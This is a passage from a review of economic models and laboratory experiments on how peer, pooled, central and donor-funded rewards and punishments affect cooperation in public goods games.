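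Rewards can also reduce total welfare. Suppose that r = 1.2 in a large population with groups of five, so that each contribution of 1 adds only 0.2 to welfare and the contributor loses 0.76. If a quarter of the institution's spending goes on administration (a = 0.75), it must spend about 1.01 per contributor to offset this loss, of which 0.25 goes on administration and is lost. Full cooperation would then leave the population about 0.05 per player worse off than if nobody contributed and the institution didn't exist.

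When a is above 1, every reward creates wealth, so very large rewards can raise welfare even after everyone is already willing to contribute.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a single intermediate reward maximises welfare when a = 1, and that there can be several local optima at other values of a. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds a large gap between the incentive that maximises welfare and the one that is cheapest or produces the most cooperation.

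In their theorem about intermediate rewards, Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only while both strategies are present, so slower transitions count for more and long periods of full cooperation don't count at all. If a = 1, larger rewards increase the time spent in full cooperation without reducing the payoffs there, so long-run average welfare would keep rising towards its maximum. The exact optimum therefore depends on this way of counting, though the argument that incentives can cost too much does not.

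### Paying the people who reward or punish

An institution can also support peer incentives instead of replacing them. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* compares the two approaches in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player is a pure cooperator, a defector, a punisher or a rewarder. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate, but punishers also give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, and rewarders do so to increase a cooperating partner's.

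Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The table adds peer incentives that lower the giver's payoff by 0.6 and change the partner's by 3, one of the cases the study simulates. Each row shows a player's payoffs against the partners named at the top.

| Player | Pure cooperator | Defector | Punisher | Rewarder |
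|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Punisher | 3 | −0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Rewarder | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

A punisher who meets only cooperators earns as much as a pure cooperator, whereas a rewarder who meets only cooperators earns 0.6 less. Each reward adds 2.4 to the players' total payoff, while each punishment removes 3.6. The study therefore finds that peer punishment raises cooperation most and peer reward is better for welfare. This advantage depends on rewards being worth more than they cost, and here they are worth five times their cost.

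The institution can add 1 to the payoff of any strategy it supports. The study tests this support on all seven combinations of pure cooperators, punishers and rewarders (each alone, each pair, and all three). It also tests fines of 1 on the seven combinations of defectors, punishers and rewarders. The strategies start in equal numbers on a grid of 10,000 players, who interact with their four neighbours.

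| Institutional policy | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Support pure cooperators | No improvement |
| Support punishers | Large improvement |
| Support punishers and rewarders | Largest improvement from rewards |
| Support all three | Large, but less than without pure cooperators |
| Fine defectors | Largest improvement from fines |
| Fine defectors and rewarders | Slightly less than fining defectors alone |
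| Fine defectors and punishers | Clearly less than fining defectors alone |
| Fine punishers, or punishers and rewarders | Cooperation nearly disappears |

The improvements occur only if peer incentives cost little enough and change payoffs enough. When an incentive cost 0.6 and changed a payoff by 1 or less, cooperation died out under every policy. When it changed a payoff by 3, fining defectors slowed the decline, but cooperators still fell from three-quarters of the population to less than a quarter. Defectors survived in every case.

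Supporting rewarders improved welfare more than supporting punishers did, and supporting both groups added almost nothing over supporting rewarders alone. Fining rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as fining punishers. The policy that best protects cooperation may therefore not be the best for the players, even when it pays people instead of fining them.

Supporting peer enforcers helps because it offsets what they spend on others, consistent with the earlier result that people who provide rewards need rewards themselves. Paying pure cooperators has the opposite effect because it helps them displace the punishers and rewarders who restrain defectors.

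But the subsidy for pure cooperators was also too small to work directly. It raises their payoff against another pure cooperator from 3 to 4, while a defector earns 5 against the same opponent. A subsidy of more than 2 would make cooperation the better choice against either a pure cooperator or a defector. In the study's well-mixed version, a subsidy that just cancelled the gain from defecting drew most populations towards pure cooperation, although that state wasn't stable. The grid results therefore show that a weak subsidy does more good when it goes to peer enforcers, not that paying contributors is ineffective in general.

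Targeting enforcers also requires more information than paying contributors, because the institution has to know who rewards or punishes others. People might start giving token rewards to qualify for support, a behavior that none of the four strategies includes. The results of this two-player game may also change in a public goods game, where one player's rewards can make another's unnecessary.

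## Laboratory experiments on rewards between peers

Participants in public goods experiments usually contribute more when they can reward each other, but the size and duration of the increase depend on the rules. Rewards that only move money from one player to another have a weak effect that fades. Rewards worth three times their cost to the giver work better, and groups whose members can recognise each other have kept using them for 50 rounds. Players in such groups seldom stop rewarding, but they may come to reward anyone who rewards them, even people who don't contribute.

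### One-for-one rewards

Economists usually test peer rewards in two stages. Players first decide how much to contribute. They then see what each of the others contributed and can pay to raise particular players' earnings. Comparison groups play only the first stage.

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, used this design with students at Indiana University in fixed groups of four. In each round, players divided six tokens between a private account, which paid them 10 cents per token, and a group account, which paid every member 5 cents per token (r = 2). After ten rounds, nine groups played ten more with a reward stage, in which each player received another six tokens and could keep them for 10 cents each or give them to other members, who received the 10 cents instead. Nine comparison groups received the extra 60 cents per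 player without a reward stage. Everyone knew which round was the last. The computer listed contributions in a new random order each time, so players couldn't build a reputation or return a favour to a particular person.

Both sets of groups contributed a little over half of their tokens in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, the groups with rewards contributed 59% and the comparison groups 43%. This difference of 16 percentage points is sizable but significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.089), and nine groups in each condition were too few to measure it precisely.

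Contributions in the reward groups fell sharply from round 17. In the last round they were 20%, compared with 31% in the comparison groups, but the difference was not significant. In three additional groups that had 20 rounds with rewards, contributions fell to 11% by the end.

Players gave away 41% of their second-stage tokens in the first reward round and 3% in the last. Rewards averaged 25 cents per player in the first round, slightly less than the 30 cents a player gives up by contributing all six tokens, and less than 2 cents in the last. They also did little to encourage full contributions, because players who contributed far more than the others received no more than those who were just above average. Nevertheless, Sefton and colleagues estimated that a reward of one token raised the recipient's next contribution by about one token.

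In another nine groups, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings instead. Contributions again averaged 59%, but they were still at 51% in the last round. This may be because punishment, unlike rewards, can work merely as a threat. But punishment was expensive, and players in these groups earned about 125 cents a round, compared with 146 in the comparison groups and 156 in the groups with rewards.

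### Rewards worth three times their cost

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, tested peer rewards under more favourable conditions. The 192 students from the Boston area stayed in groups of four for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each player received 20 units per round, and contributions grew by a factor of 1.6. Players then decided separately for each partner whether to pay 4 units to give that partner 12. They kept their identification numbers throughout and could see who had rewarded them.

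| Second stage | Groups | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Rewards | 11 | 8 |
| Punishments | 10 | 8 |
| Rewards and punishments | 11 | 9 |

Contributions fell to zero in five of the 16 comparison groups, but cooperation failed in only one of the 11 groups with rewards. Between the first and last rounds, contributions rose in the reward groups and fell in the comparison groups. The use of rewards also increased over time, whereas Sefton and colleagues found that it decreased.

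These rewards were large enough that they could make contributing more profitable than free-riding. A player who contributes all 20 units gets 8 back, and the net loss of 12 equals the value of one partner's reward. Free-riding therefore brings no gain if one partner responds by withholding a reward, and a loss if two do.

Rand and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to repeated play with recognisable partners. But their rewards also had a higher impact-to-cost ratio than Sefton and colleagues' (3 instead of 1), and the game was longer and had no announced end. Comparing the two experiments can't show which of these changes mattered.

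Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, varied the ratio of a reward's value to its cost within one experiment. Groups of four played ten rounds with the same endowment and multiplication factor as Rand and colleagues' groups, and players could pay 1 unit to give a partner either 1 or 3 units. According to Nosenzo and Sefton, the rewards worth 3 units raised contributions, while one-for-one rewards had at most a weak effect in this and other experiments.

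| | Sefton and colleagues | Rand and colleagues | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with rewards | 10, end announced | 50, end not announced | 10 |
| Multiplication factor, r | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Impact-to-cost ratio | 1 | 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Loss from contributing everything | 30 cents | 12 units | 12 units |
| Most that three partners can give | 180 cents | 36 units | 3 or 9 units |

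Even at the higher ratio, Sutter and colleagues' rewards could cover the cost of contributing 15 units but not all 20. This makes their effect more impressive than the effect of the much larger rewards Rand and colleagues used.

In some of Sutter and colleagues' groups, members voted on whether to add rewards, punishments or neither to the game. Voting cost a small amount, and those who abstained had to accept the result. When the ratio of effect to cost was 3, groups chose rewards almost every time. When it was 1, they preferred the game with neither. They very rarely chose punishment, although Sutter and colleagues found it more effective than rewards at sustaining high contributions.

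Groups also contributed more under rules they had chosen than under the same rules imposed by the experimenters. Sutter and colleagues conclude that taking part in the decision encourages cooperation. The groups that chose rewards may instead have been more cooperative to begin with, but this can't explain much of the difference at the higher ratio, where nearly all groups chose rewards.

### What the impact-to-cost ratio changes

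Players may have voted for high-ratio rewards to earn income by exchanging them rather than to encourage contributions. In Sutter and colleagues' game, these exchanges bring each player 6 units per round if everyone rewards everyone else.

In Rand and colleagues' game, the income from rewards can be larger than the gain from the public good. Full contribution raises each player's earnings from 20 to 32 units per round, and full rewarding adds another 24. Players in a group that contributed nothing but gave half of the possible rewards would earn 32 each, the most that players in a group with only punishments could earn. Every group with rewards gave at least half of the possible rewards on average. As expected, the lowest-earning of these groups earned more than the highest-earning group with only punishments, so this comparison is not evidence about contributions. The outcomes by group are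 better evidence, and they were about equally good with rewards and with punishments.

Vyrastekova and van Soest (2008), in *On the (in)effectiveness of rewards in sustaining cooperation*, give two reasons why a higher ratio can also affect cooperation. A free-rider loses more by going without rewards, and people may be more willing to give them when each unit they spend does more good.

One experiment tested rewards between peers in a common-pool game, in which players cooperate by limiting how much they take from a shared resource. Sixteen groups of five played 15 rounds without rewards and 15 with them. Each unit a player spent on a reward gave the recipient one unit in half of the groups and three units in the other half. Players' identifiers changed every round. One-for-one rewards had no detectable effect on how much players took, but players took significantly less when rewards were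 three-for-one. Excluding the rewards themselves, players earned 86% of what self-interested players would earn in theory with one-for-one rewards, and 121% with three-for-one rewards. Full cooperation would have produced 156%.

This is the clearest evidence that the ratio matters, because nothing else differed between the two sets of groups. But a higher ratio also makes it profitable for two players to exchange rewards, so the result doesn't show that players gave rewards to encourage restraint. Vyrastekova and van Soest suggest that, with identities hidden, some players may have looked at how others treated the resource to pick promising partners for an exchange.

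### Rewarding contributions or returning favours

Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2011), in *Carrots without Bite*, let players of the same common-pool game recognise each other from round to round. Each player had 12 reward tokens per reward stage, worth 1 unit each if kept and 3 if given away, and could divide them among the other four group members in any way. Some groups had one reward stage per round and others had two.

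Players gave away at least half of their tokens as rewards at the start, and more as the game went on. Yet they took no less from the resource than they had without rewards.

In the groups with two reward stages, players initially sent about two tokens to each partner, and about a quarter of a token less for each unit that the partner took above the other members' average. From the second reward round onward, the amount a partner took had no detectable effect on rewards. By the tenth round, players sent 0.94 tokens for each token they had last received from that partner, and the statistical model explained 84% of the variation in first-stage rewards, up from 2% at the start. Almost half of the exchanges between pairs lasted at least ten of the 15 rounds.

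Stoop and colleagues also tested groups in which players' identities changed every round. Nearly half of these players took the same amount from the resource in at least 12 of the 15 rounds, compared with about a third when identities were fixed. They seem to have done this so that their exchange partners could recognize them again. When two such players took different amounts, the one who took less didn't receive more from the exchange. A similar search for partners could explain some of the cooperation that Vyrastekova and van Soest observed.

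Stoop and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Rand and colleagues to the limit on rewards. Rand and colleagues' players could give each partner only one reward per round, so they needed the goodwill of all three partners to earn the most. In the common-pool game, one partner was enough. If two players give each other all 12 of their tokens, each ends up with 36 units instead of 12, however they treat the resource. That gain of 24 units is twice what each player would gain if the whole group moved from self-interested play to full cooperation.

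Whether rewards sustain cooperation also depends on the type of game. Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2018), in *Rewards and cooperation in social dilemma games*, found that rewards sustained cooperation in a public goods game but were much less effective in an otherwise identical game in which players could also take from the common pot. The 2011 result is therefore a poor guide to how often rewards fail in ordinary public goods games, though it does show that people can reward each other generously without helping the wider group.

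Players in Rand and colleagues' experiment did take contributions into account. They were less likely to reward people who contributed less than the group average, and a contribution had a better than even chance of earning a reward only if it was 16 units or more. But this doesn't fully separate the two motives, since people who contribute more may also be better at returning rewards. In the one group where contributions failed, three of the six pairs still rewarded each other consistently.

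Among the groups that could both reward and punish, those more likely to reward good contributors also contributed more, even after Rand and colleagues controlled for first-round contributions. This supports the view that rewarding contributors helps, although it is a correlation across only ten groups.

### Average effects across experiments

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combines 187 results on incentives in public goods games and other social dilemmas. It measures each effect as the difference in cooperation between people with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. On this scale, the 16-point difference in Sefton and colleagues' experiment is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 1.83.

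| Experiments | Effect of rewards | Effect of punishments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| One round | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Repeated | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Public goods games only | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The overall difference between the effects of rewards and punishments was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and in repeated games the two effects were almost the same. In games played once, the effect of rewards was too small to distinguish from zero.

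The overall figure of 0.51 mainly reflects rewards from a central source, which accounted for all but seven of the 26 results in Balliet and colleagues' comparison of reward sources. Those seven involved rewards from other players. Their average was nearly the same, 0.52, but with so few results the true average could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.80. The low figure for public goods games is also hard to interpret, because many of those experiments had only one round and used centrally provided rewards.

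Balliet and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of rewards depends on the impact-to-cost ratio. In a later review, Nosenzo and Sefton distinguish experiments by this ratio and conclude that rewards can be expected to work only if they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. They also judge high-ratio rewards to be as effective as high-ratio punishments, which is more favourable to rewards than Sutter and colleagues' own conclusion.

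### Second-order free-riding in the laboratory

In the simpler models of peer rewarding, contributors stop giving rewards and contributions then collapse. Sefton and colleagues' results roughly follow this order. Average contributions over the ten reward rounds were about the same as in the first, while players gave away only 19% of their reward tokens, less than half of the initial share. Contributions collapsed later. However, the approaching end of the game may also have discouraged players from rewarding. The people who contributed most also tended to give the most rewards, so players did not divide clearly into rewarders and contributors who left the rewarding to others.

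Players in Rand and colleagues' experiment gave more rewards as the game went on, which contradicts the prediction. Unlike in the simpler models, partners could see who had stopped giving rewards and respond in kind, so a player who saved 4 units by withholding a reward risked losing 12 in the next round. Each reward was also part of an exchange between two people, and Pal and Hilbe note that second-order free-riding doesn't arise in pairs, which helps to explain the result.

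Four of the groups sustained full contributions even though some players withheld rewards, which fits Pal and Hilbe's finding that large rewards can support cooperation without everyone giving them.

Exchanging rewards in pairs creates another free-rider problem, however, because somebody has to stop rewarding a partner who doesn't contribute. In Rand and colleagues' game, a player who does this saves 4 units per round but loses 12 if the partner retaliates. If the partner gives in and contributes 20 units, every member of the group receives 8 units, including those who kept rewarding the free-rider. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else risk retaliation. For this reason, Stoop and colleagues call withholding rewards a second-order public good, and players in their 2011 experiment hardly ever did it.

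## Laboratory experiments on pooled and centrally allocated rewards

Pooling the money for rewards does little to raise contributions unless players can expect to receive more when they contribute more. Balliet and colleagues found similar averages for central and peer rewards, but these came from different experiments. Nosenzo and Sefton compared the two directly, with the same budget and the same kind of reward, and found a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Other experiments produced larger gains but changed several things at once.

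### One monitor or every member

Nosenzo and Sefton had 150 participants at the University of Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Some groups played with punishment, and thirty played with rewards or served as a comparison. Each player had 20 tokens per round. A token was worth 3 points in the private account and gave every member 2 points in the group account (r = 2). In a second stage, each group received 24 more tokens, again worth 3 points each.

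In ten comparison groups, every member kept 8 of the extra tokens. In another ten groups, members could give some of their 8 tokens to each other. In the last ten, one randomly chosen member, the monitor, received all 24 tokens and could keep them or give them away. The same person was monitor in every round. All rewards were one-for-one transfers.

A monitor had enough tokens to make free-riding unprofitable. A member who contributed nothing gained 20 points in the first stage, but would lose 24 if the monitor gave 8 tokens only to full contributors. Monitors also had a reason to do this, because a monitor earned 144 points if everyone contributed fully and the tokens were shared equally, compared with 132 if nobody contributed and the monitor kept all the tokens. But a monitor who contributed nothing and kept the tokens while the other two contributed fully would earn 212. A monitor therefore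 benefited from rewarding others only if it affected later rounds.

Contributions averaged 43% of the endowment in the comparison groups, 45% with peer rewards and 56% with a monitor. None of these differences was significant, but with ten groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit from monitors. Players contributed their whole endowment about half the time or more in four of the ten groups with a monitor and in one of the ten comparison groups.

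Since one-for-one rewards don't change a group's total earnings, average earnings depended only on contributions. They ranged from 84 points per player with no contributions to 144 with full contributions. The average contributions imply about 110 points in the comparison groups, 111 with peer rewards and 118 with a monitor. Earnings varied more from group to group with a monitor.

Some monitors kept the tokens for themselves. Others gave them out so erratically that members couldn't tell what would earn a reward. In the reward groups, people who had contributed at least as much as the others tended to contribute less if they received nothing, while below-average contributors changed their contributions little whether or not they were rewarded.

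Punishment was clearly less effective under central control. It raised contributions to 89% when every member could punish, but only to 55% when the monitor alone could. Nosenzo and Sefton suggest rotating or electing monitors to limit the damage a bad one can do. They also expect monitors of larger groups to have more reason to use their budget well. In a group of five with 8 tokens per member, for example, the monitor would earn 224 points if everyone cooperated fully and rewards were equal, but 180 if nobody contributed and the monitor kept everything.

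### Leaders who divide the public good

A leader has more power over free-riders if they can withhold the public good itself. In *Hierarchy and opportunism in teams*, Van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton (2009) compared equal division of a team's output with division by a leader who saw the contributions. According to Nosenzo and Sefton, having a leader raised contributions by 73% and team earnings by 37%. Cooperation broke down in teams whose leaders took an unfair share.

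*The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 36 groups of four. Players had 20 points in each of ten rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In half the groups, one randomly chosen member, the allocator, divided the proceeds. Allocators had to contribute all 20 points, because an allocator who could keep the proceeds would lose nothing by contributing. To match this, one member of each comparison group also had to contribute everything.

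| Average per round, in points | Equal division | Allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution by each of the other three members | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| Earnings of each of these members | 30.0 | 26.5 |
| Earnings of the allocator or forced contributor | 19.9 | 39.3 |
| Average earnings in the group | 27.5 | 29.7 |

The group gained overall, but allocators took more points than the group gained. They kept the 32 points their own contribution produced and about 7 of the points the others' contributions produced. The other members still got back more than they put in.

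Allocators would look better for the other members in a comparison with an ordinary game, because under equal division each member received 8 points from one player's forced contribution. If that player had contributed 9.9 points like everyone else, each member would have earned about 25.9 points, slightly less than members earned with an allocator.

Standard theory again predicts that the other members will contribute nothing, because a self-interested allocator would keep everything. In practice, allocators most often returned exactly 1.6 times what a member had contributed, and the member nearly always contributed everything in the next round. Contributions rose during the first half of the game and fell in the second, when allocators returned less. Karakostas and colleagues conclude that concern for others and the prospect of future contributions influenced the allocators.

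They also tested public goods whose size depended on a single contribution. When only the highest contribution counted, having an allocator roughly doubled the other members' contributions, from 6.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the increase was wasted, and average earnings did not rise. When only the lowest contribution counted, having an allocator made no significant difference.

In *Motivating teammates*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) instead gave leaders a separate budget after the team had shared its output equally. Leaders chose in advance whether to use it for rewards or punishments. Nosenzo and Sefton report that nearly all leaders chose rewards at first, but contributions fell over time with rewards and rose with punishments. Leaders then became less inclined to choose rewards. These rewards did worse than division by a leader, possibly because a free-rider who received no reward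 still kept an equal share of the output.

None of these three experiments included peer rewards. They show that a leader can raise contributions, but not that a leader does better than the members would by rewarding each other.

### Peer-directed rewards financed by a tax

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, pooled the money but let every member decide who should receive it. Their 64 participants, students at Beijing Normal University, stayed in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round with rewards worked as follows:

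1. The group plays an ordinary public goods game, in which each player has 20 units and r is 1.6.
2. A tax takes 20% of each player's income, including money the player didn't contribute.
3. Each player sees the contributions and divides 30 points among the other three players.
4. The players receive the tax revenue in proportion to their points. There are always 120 points, so each is worth 1/120 of the revenue.

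The budget balances however the players divide their points, so the scheme needs no outside money. Nobody can save money by refusing to reward others, which removes the usual form of second-order free-riding. But if players give everyone the same number of points, self-interested players have no reason to contribute.

If a player contributes x, the group's average contribution is x̄, and the player receives g points, then the payoff is

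0.8(20 − x + 1.6x̄) + gR/120

where R, the tax revenue, is 0.8(20 + 0.6x̄). If everyone contributes 20 and receives 30 points, each player pays 6.4 in tax, gets 6.4 back and finishes with 32. A lone defector among full contributors has an income of 44 before tax and keeps 35.2 even without receiving any points. Full contribution therefore can't be an equilibrium among self-interested players.

A lower level of contributions can be an equilibrium. Suppose that everyone contributes x and that players give no points to anyone who contributes nothing. A contributor earns 20 + 0.6x, while a defector earns 0.8(20 + 1.2x), or 16 + 0.96x. Defecting therefore earns no more than contributing if x is at most 11.1. Yang and colleagues prove that any common contribution from 0 to 11.1 can be an equilibrium if players divide their points suitably. In theory, the scheme can fail completely or sustain contributions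 of just over half the endowment.

Eight groups played ten rounds without rewards and then ten with them. The other eight played in the opposite order.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | First five rounds | Last five rounds | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards, played first | 10.9 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Rewards, played first | 10.0 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| No rewards, played second | 9.1 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
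| Rewards, played second | 14.7 | 14.1 | 14.4 |

The reported significance levels imply that all 16 groups contributed more with rewards than without. In groups new to the game, contributions started no higher with rewards than without, but then rose instead of falling. The effect was larger in groups that had already played without rewards. Part of their increase may have come from the restart itself, because contributions often jump when a new part of an experiment begins.

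Contributions averaged about 63% of the endowment across all 16 groups with rewards. Yang and colleagues describe them as reaching about 70%, well above the equilibrium limit of 11.1, but this is true only of the groups that played with rewards second. The groups that started with rewards averaged 10.7, just below the limit. The upward trend also excludes the last round, when players have no later rounds to consider. Even so, the scheme prevented the usual decline for most of the game, which one-for-one peer rewards have generally not done.

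Players gave an average of 15 points to the highest contributor among the other three, 10 to the next and 5 to the lowest. As a result, high contributors earned only slightly less than the group average, whereas without rewards they earned significantly less.

Yang and colleagues argue that this smaller gap kept conditional cooperators from reducing their contributions. In an ordinary public goods game, someone who contributes 4 units more than the others earns 4 units less. According to their estimates, the most common type of player they identified would then reduce the next contribution by about 3 units. In simulations using similar estimates, contributions fell without rewards and rose with them for many mixtures of player types. But the estimates came from the same 64 players, so the simulations are not an independent test of the explanation.

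The tax by itself also encourages contributions. Each unit contributed normally costs the contributor 0.6. With a 20% tax and an equal refund to everyone, the cost falls to 0.45 because the contributor pays less tax. The experiment had no groups with a tax and an automatic equal refund, so it can't separate the tax's effect from the effect of the rewards.

### Fixed rules instead of discretion

Yang and colleagues present their scheme as one that does not require a central authority to know who contributed what. But an authority that can tax everyone's income, including what they kept for themselves, could work out what each person contributed. It could then use a fixed rule instead of having the players assign points.

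Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, tested such a rule. Players receive an amount β for each unit they contribute above the average of the other members, and pay β for each unit below it. The payments and charges always add up to zero. In a linear game, contributing one more unit changes a player's payoff by

r/G + β − 1

so contributing is worthwhile whenever β exceeds 1 − r/G. With r = 3 and groups of five, β must be above 0.4. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that four players contribute 1 while the fifth defects. The defector pays 0.5 and finishes with 1.9, less than the 2 that everyone earns from full contribution. Each contributor receives 0.125. If everyone contributes, nobody pays or receives anything, so the scheme costs nothing once it has succeeded.

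Falkinger and colleagues found that contributions moved quickly towards the efficient level when they introduced the rule. Yang and colleagues object that real authorities seldom have the information it requires and that it needs higher charges than ordinary taxes. In their own game, β would have to exceed 0.6, so a lone free-rider would pay at least 12 units out of an income of 44, or 27%. This is slightly more than their 20% tax, and full contributors would pay nothing.

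An even simpler rule divides the public good in proportion to contributions. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* reports an experiment in which 756 people, in groups of four, played under several rules for dividing a common fund. Contributions declined when the group shared the fund equally. *Deep mechanism design* reports that players with equal endowments quickly learned to contribute everything when their shares were proportional to their contributions. But this rule removes the dilemma, because each player gets back their own contribution with interest. It also can't be used for goods that free-riders can't be excluded from, such as clean air.

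The proportional rule also favours people who start with more. Suppose one player has 10 coins and three have 2 each, everyone contributes everything, and the fund grows by a factor of 1.6. Proportional shares give the richer player 16 coins and the others 3.2 each. Equal shares give everyone 6.4, so the richer player loses money by contributing. When players had equal endowments, an AI system learned a sharing rule that favoured contributors even more than the proportional rule does, and players preferred the AI's rule in a vote.

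Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game with institutional incentives*, studied how people respond to rewards and punishments from an institution. Both reduced free-riding, but on average players did not change their contributions in response to a reward or punishment they had just received. Self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain their choices. The prospect of a reward may therefore matter more than receiving it. This could favour fixed rules over monitors, since under fixed rules players know in advance what a contribution will earn.

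### Rewards paid by outsiders

People who pay for rewards sometimes benefit from a public good they can't provide themselves, as when donors support forest conservation abroad. Blanco, Haller and Walker (2018), in *Provision of environmental public goods*, studied groups of four "insiders", who could contribute, and four "outsiders", who could only send money to the insiders. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 to each of the eight people.

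In one version, the insiders divided the outsiders' money equally, regardless of how much each insider contributed. In another, each unit that an insider contributed released one unit from the outsiders' fund, until the fund ran out, and all four insiders shared the released unit equally. The contributor therefore got back 0.65 of each unit instead of 0.4, but still lost 0.35.

In a draft of the study, Blanco and colleagues report that insiders contributed about 25% of their endowments when outsiders could send nothing, but only 14% in either version with transfers. In the second version, the outsiders got back almost a third of what they had offered because the insiders contributed too little to claim it. The researchers suspected that insiders resented the outsiders' higher earnings in the early rounds, before transfers were possible. But contributions were just as low in extra sessions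 that allowed unconditional transfers from the start, and the researchers could not fully explain why transfers reduced contributions.

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2022), in *Competition among public good providers for donor rewards*, tested three rules that paid more to insiders who contributed more. Outsiders chose their transfers first, and insiders saw the total before contributing. The table shows how each rule would divide a fund of 60 units.

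| Insider's contribution | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Lowest contributor gets nothing | Highest contributor gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 24 | 26.7 | 60 |
| 30 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 12 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules raised contributions compared with groups without transfers, and their overall effects did not differ significantly. Giving everything to the highest contributor worked best at first, but its advantage faded. Outsiders offered similar amounts under all three rules. Struwe and colleagues conclude that excluding low contributors may be unnecessary, since proportional shares did about as well and might be politically easier to adopt.

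Outsiders also face a free-rider problem. Suppose that four self-interested insiders receive proportional shares and that each unit contributed returns 0.4 to everyone. In equilibrium, each unit an outsider adds to the reward fund raises total contributions by 1.25 units. That outsider gets back only 0.5, while the four outsiders together gain 2. The outsiders in Struwe and colleagues' experiment gave money anyway, but a scheme that relies on voluntary donors may collect less than the donors would collectively want to give.

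### Requiring agreement before a reward

Players can also keep control of their own money, with rewards taking effect only if others agree. Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* with 184 students in groups of four, using 20 points per player and a multiplication factor of 1.6. For each reward, the giver spent 2 points and the recipient gained 6.

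Under the individual rule, which is ordinary peer rewarding, every reward took effect. The majority rule required at least two of the other three members to choose the same recipient, and the unanimity rule required all three. If too few agreed, nobody paid and the recipient never learned of the proposal. Players met new partners every round, so they couldn't return favours.

Contributing all 20 points cost a player 12 points. A reward from two partners was worth exactly 12 points, and one from all three was worth 18. Rewards under both the majority and unanimity rules were therefore large enough to offset the cost of contributing, but players seldom agreed to give them. When at least one member proposed rewarding someone, the reward failed 72% of the time under the majority rule and 97% of the time under unanimity.

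The collective rules prevented misuse. A third of the proposed rewards were for players who had contributed less than the others' average. The majority rule blocked 89% of these and the unanimity rule blocked all, but both rules also blocked many rewards for high contributors. Players proposed fewer rewards as the game went on, which made agreement harder to reach.

Contributions were highest under the individual rule, lower under the majority rule and lowest under unanimity, where they were about the same as without rewards. The differences between the three rules were significant in van Miltenburg and colleagues' main analysis, but not in a more cautious analysis that allowed for players in the same session influencing each other, so the ranking is uncertain. The failed proposals still clearly show that collective decisions were hard to reach. Agreement might be easier in lasting groups,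 where members can learn what the others will support.

### Which experiments compare pool and peer rewards

Only two of the experiments with full comparisons included ordinary peer rewards.

| Experiment | What the groups had | Ordinary peer rewards? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosenzo and Sefton | No rewards, peer rewards or a monitor | Yes | Who held the reward tokens |
| van Miltenburg and colleagues | Individual, majority or unanimous decisions | Yes | How many members had to agree |
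| Karakostas and colleagues | Equal division or an allocator | No | Who divided the public good |
| Struwe and colleagues | No transfers or one of three sharing rules | No | Outside money and how it was shared |
| Yang and colleagues | No rewards or tax-financed rewards | No | The tax, compulsory rewarding and the players' choices |

Nosenzo and Sefton's experiment comes closest to comparing pool and peer rewards with everything else equal, but moving the tokens to a monitor also made that player richer at the start of the second stage. Van Miltenburg and colleagues changed only the decision rule, but their players paid for rewards individually, so they did not test a pool.

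Players contributed 63% on average in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 45% in Nosenzo and Sefton's experiment with peer rewards, even though contributing was more expensive in Yang and colleagues' game. The two results are not directly comparable, because Nosenzo and Sefton's players could keep their reward tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues' players had to give all their points away. Letting Yang and colleagues' players keep the tax money instead of assigning it to others would show how much of the scheme's success depends on compulsion. None of these experiments let contributors decide whether to pay into a shared fund, so none tested whether a voluntary reward fund collapses as the models predict.

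## Pool and peer punishment, and which system people choose

Experimenters have tested voluntary punishment funds and compared them with peer punishment more directly than anyone has compared pool and peer rewards. Two experiments tested a rule that the fund also fines contributors who don't pay into it. Players supported the fund under this rule and rarely paid into it otherwise, although players in earlier experiments had paid into a fund without such fines. Peer punishment costs nothing once everyone contributes, and many players stay with it even when theory predicts that they will switch to a fund. Only some of these findings apply to rewards, mainly because contributors need to be rewarded continually, whereas punishers have little to do once everyone complies.

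### An early punishment fund

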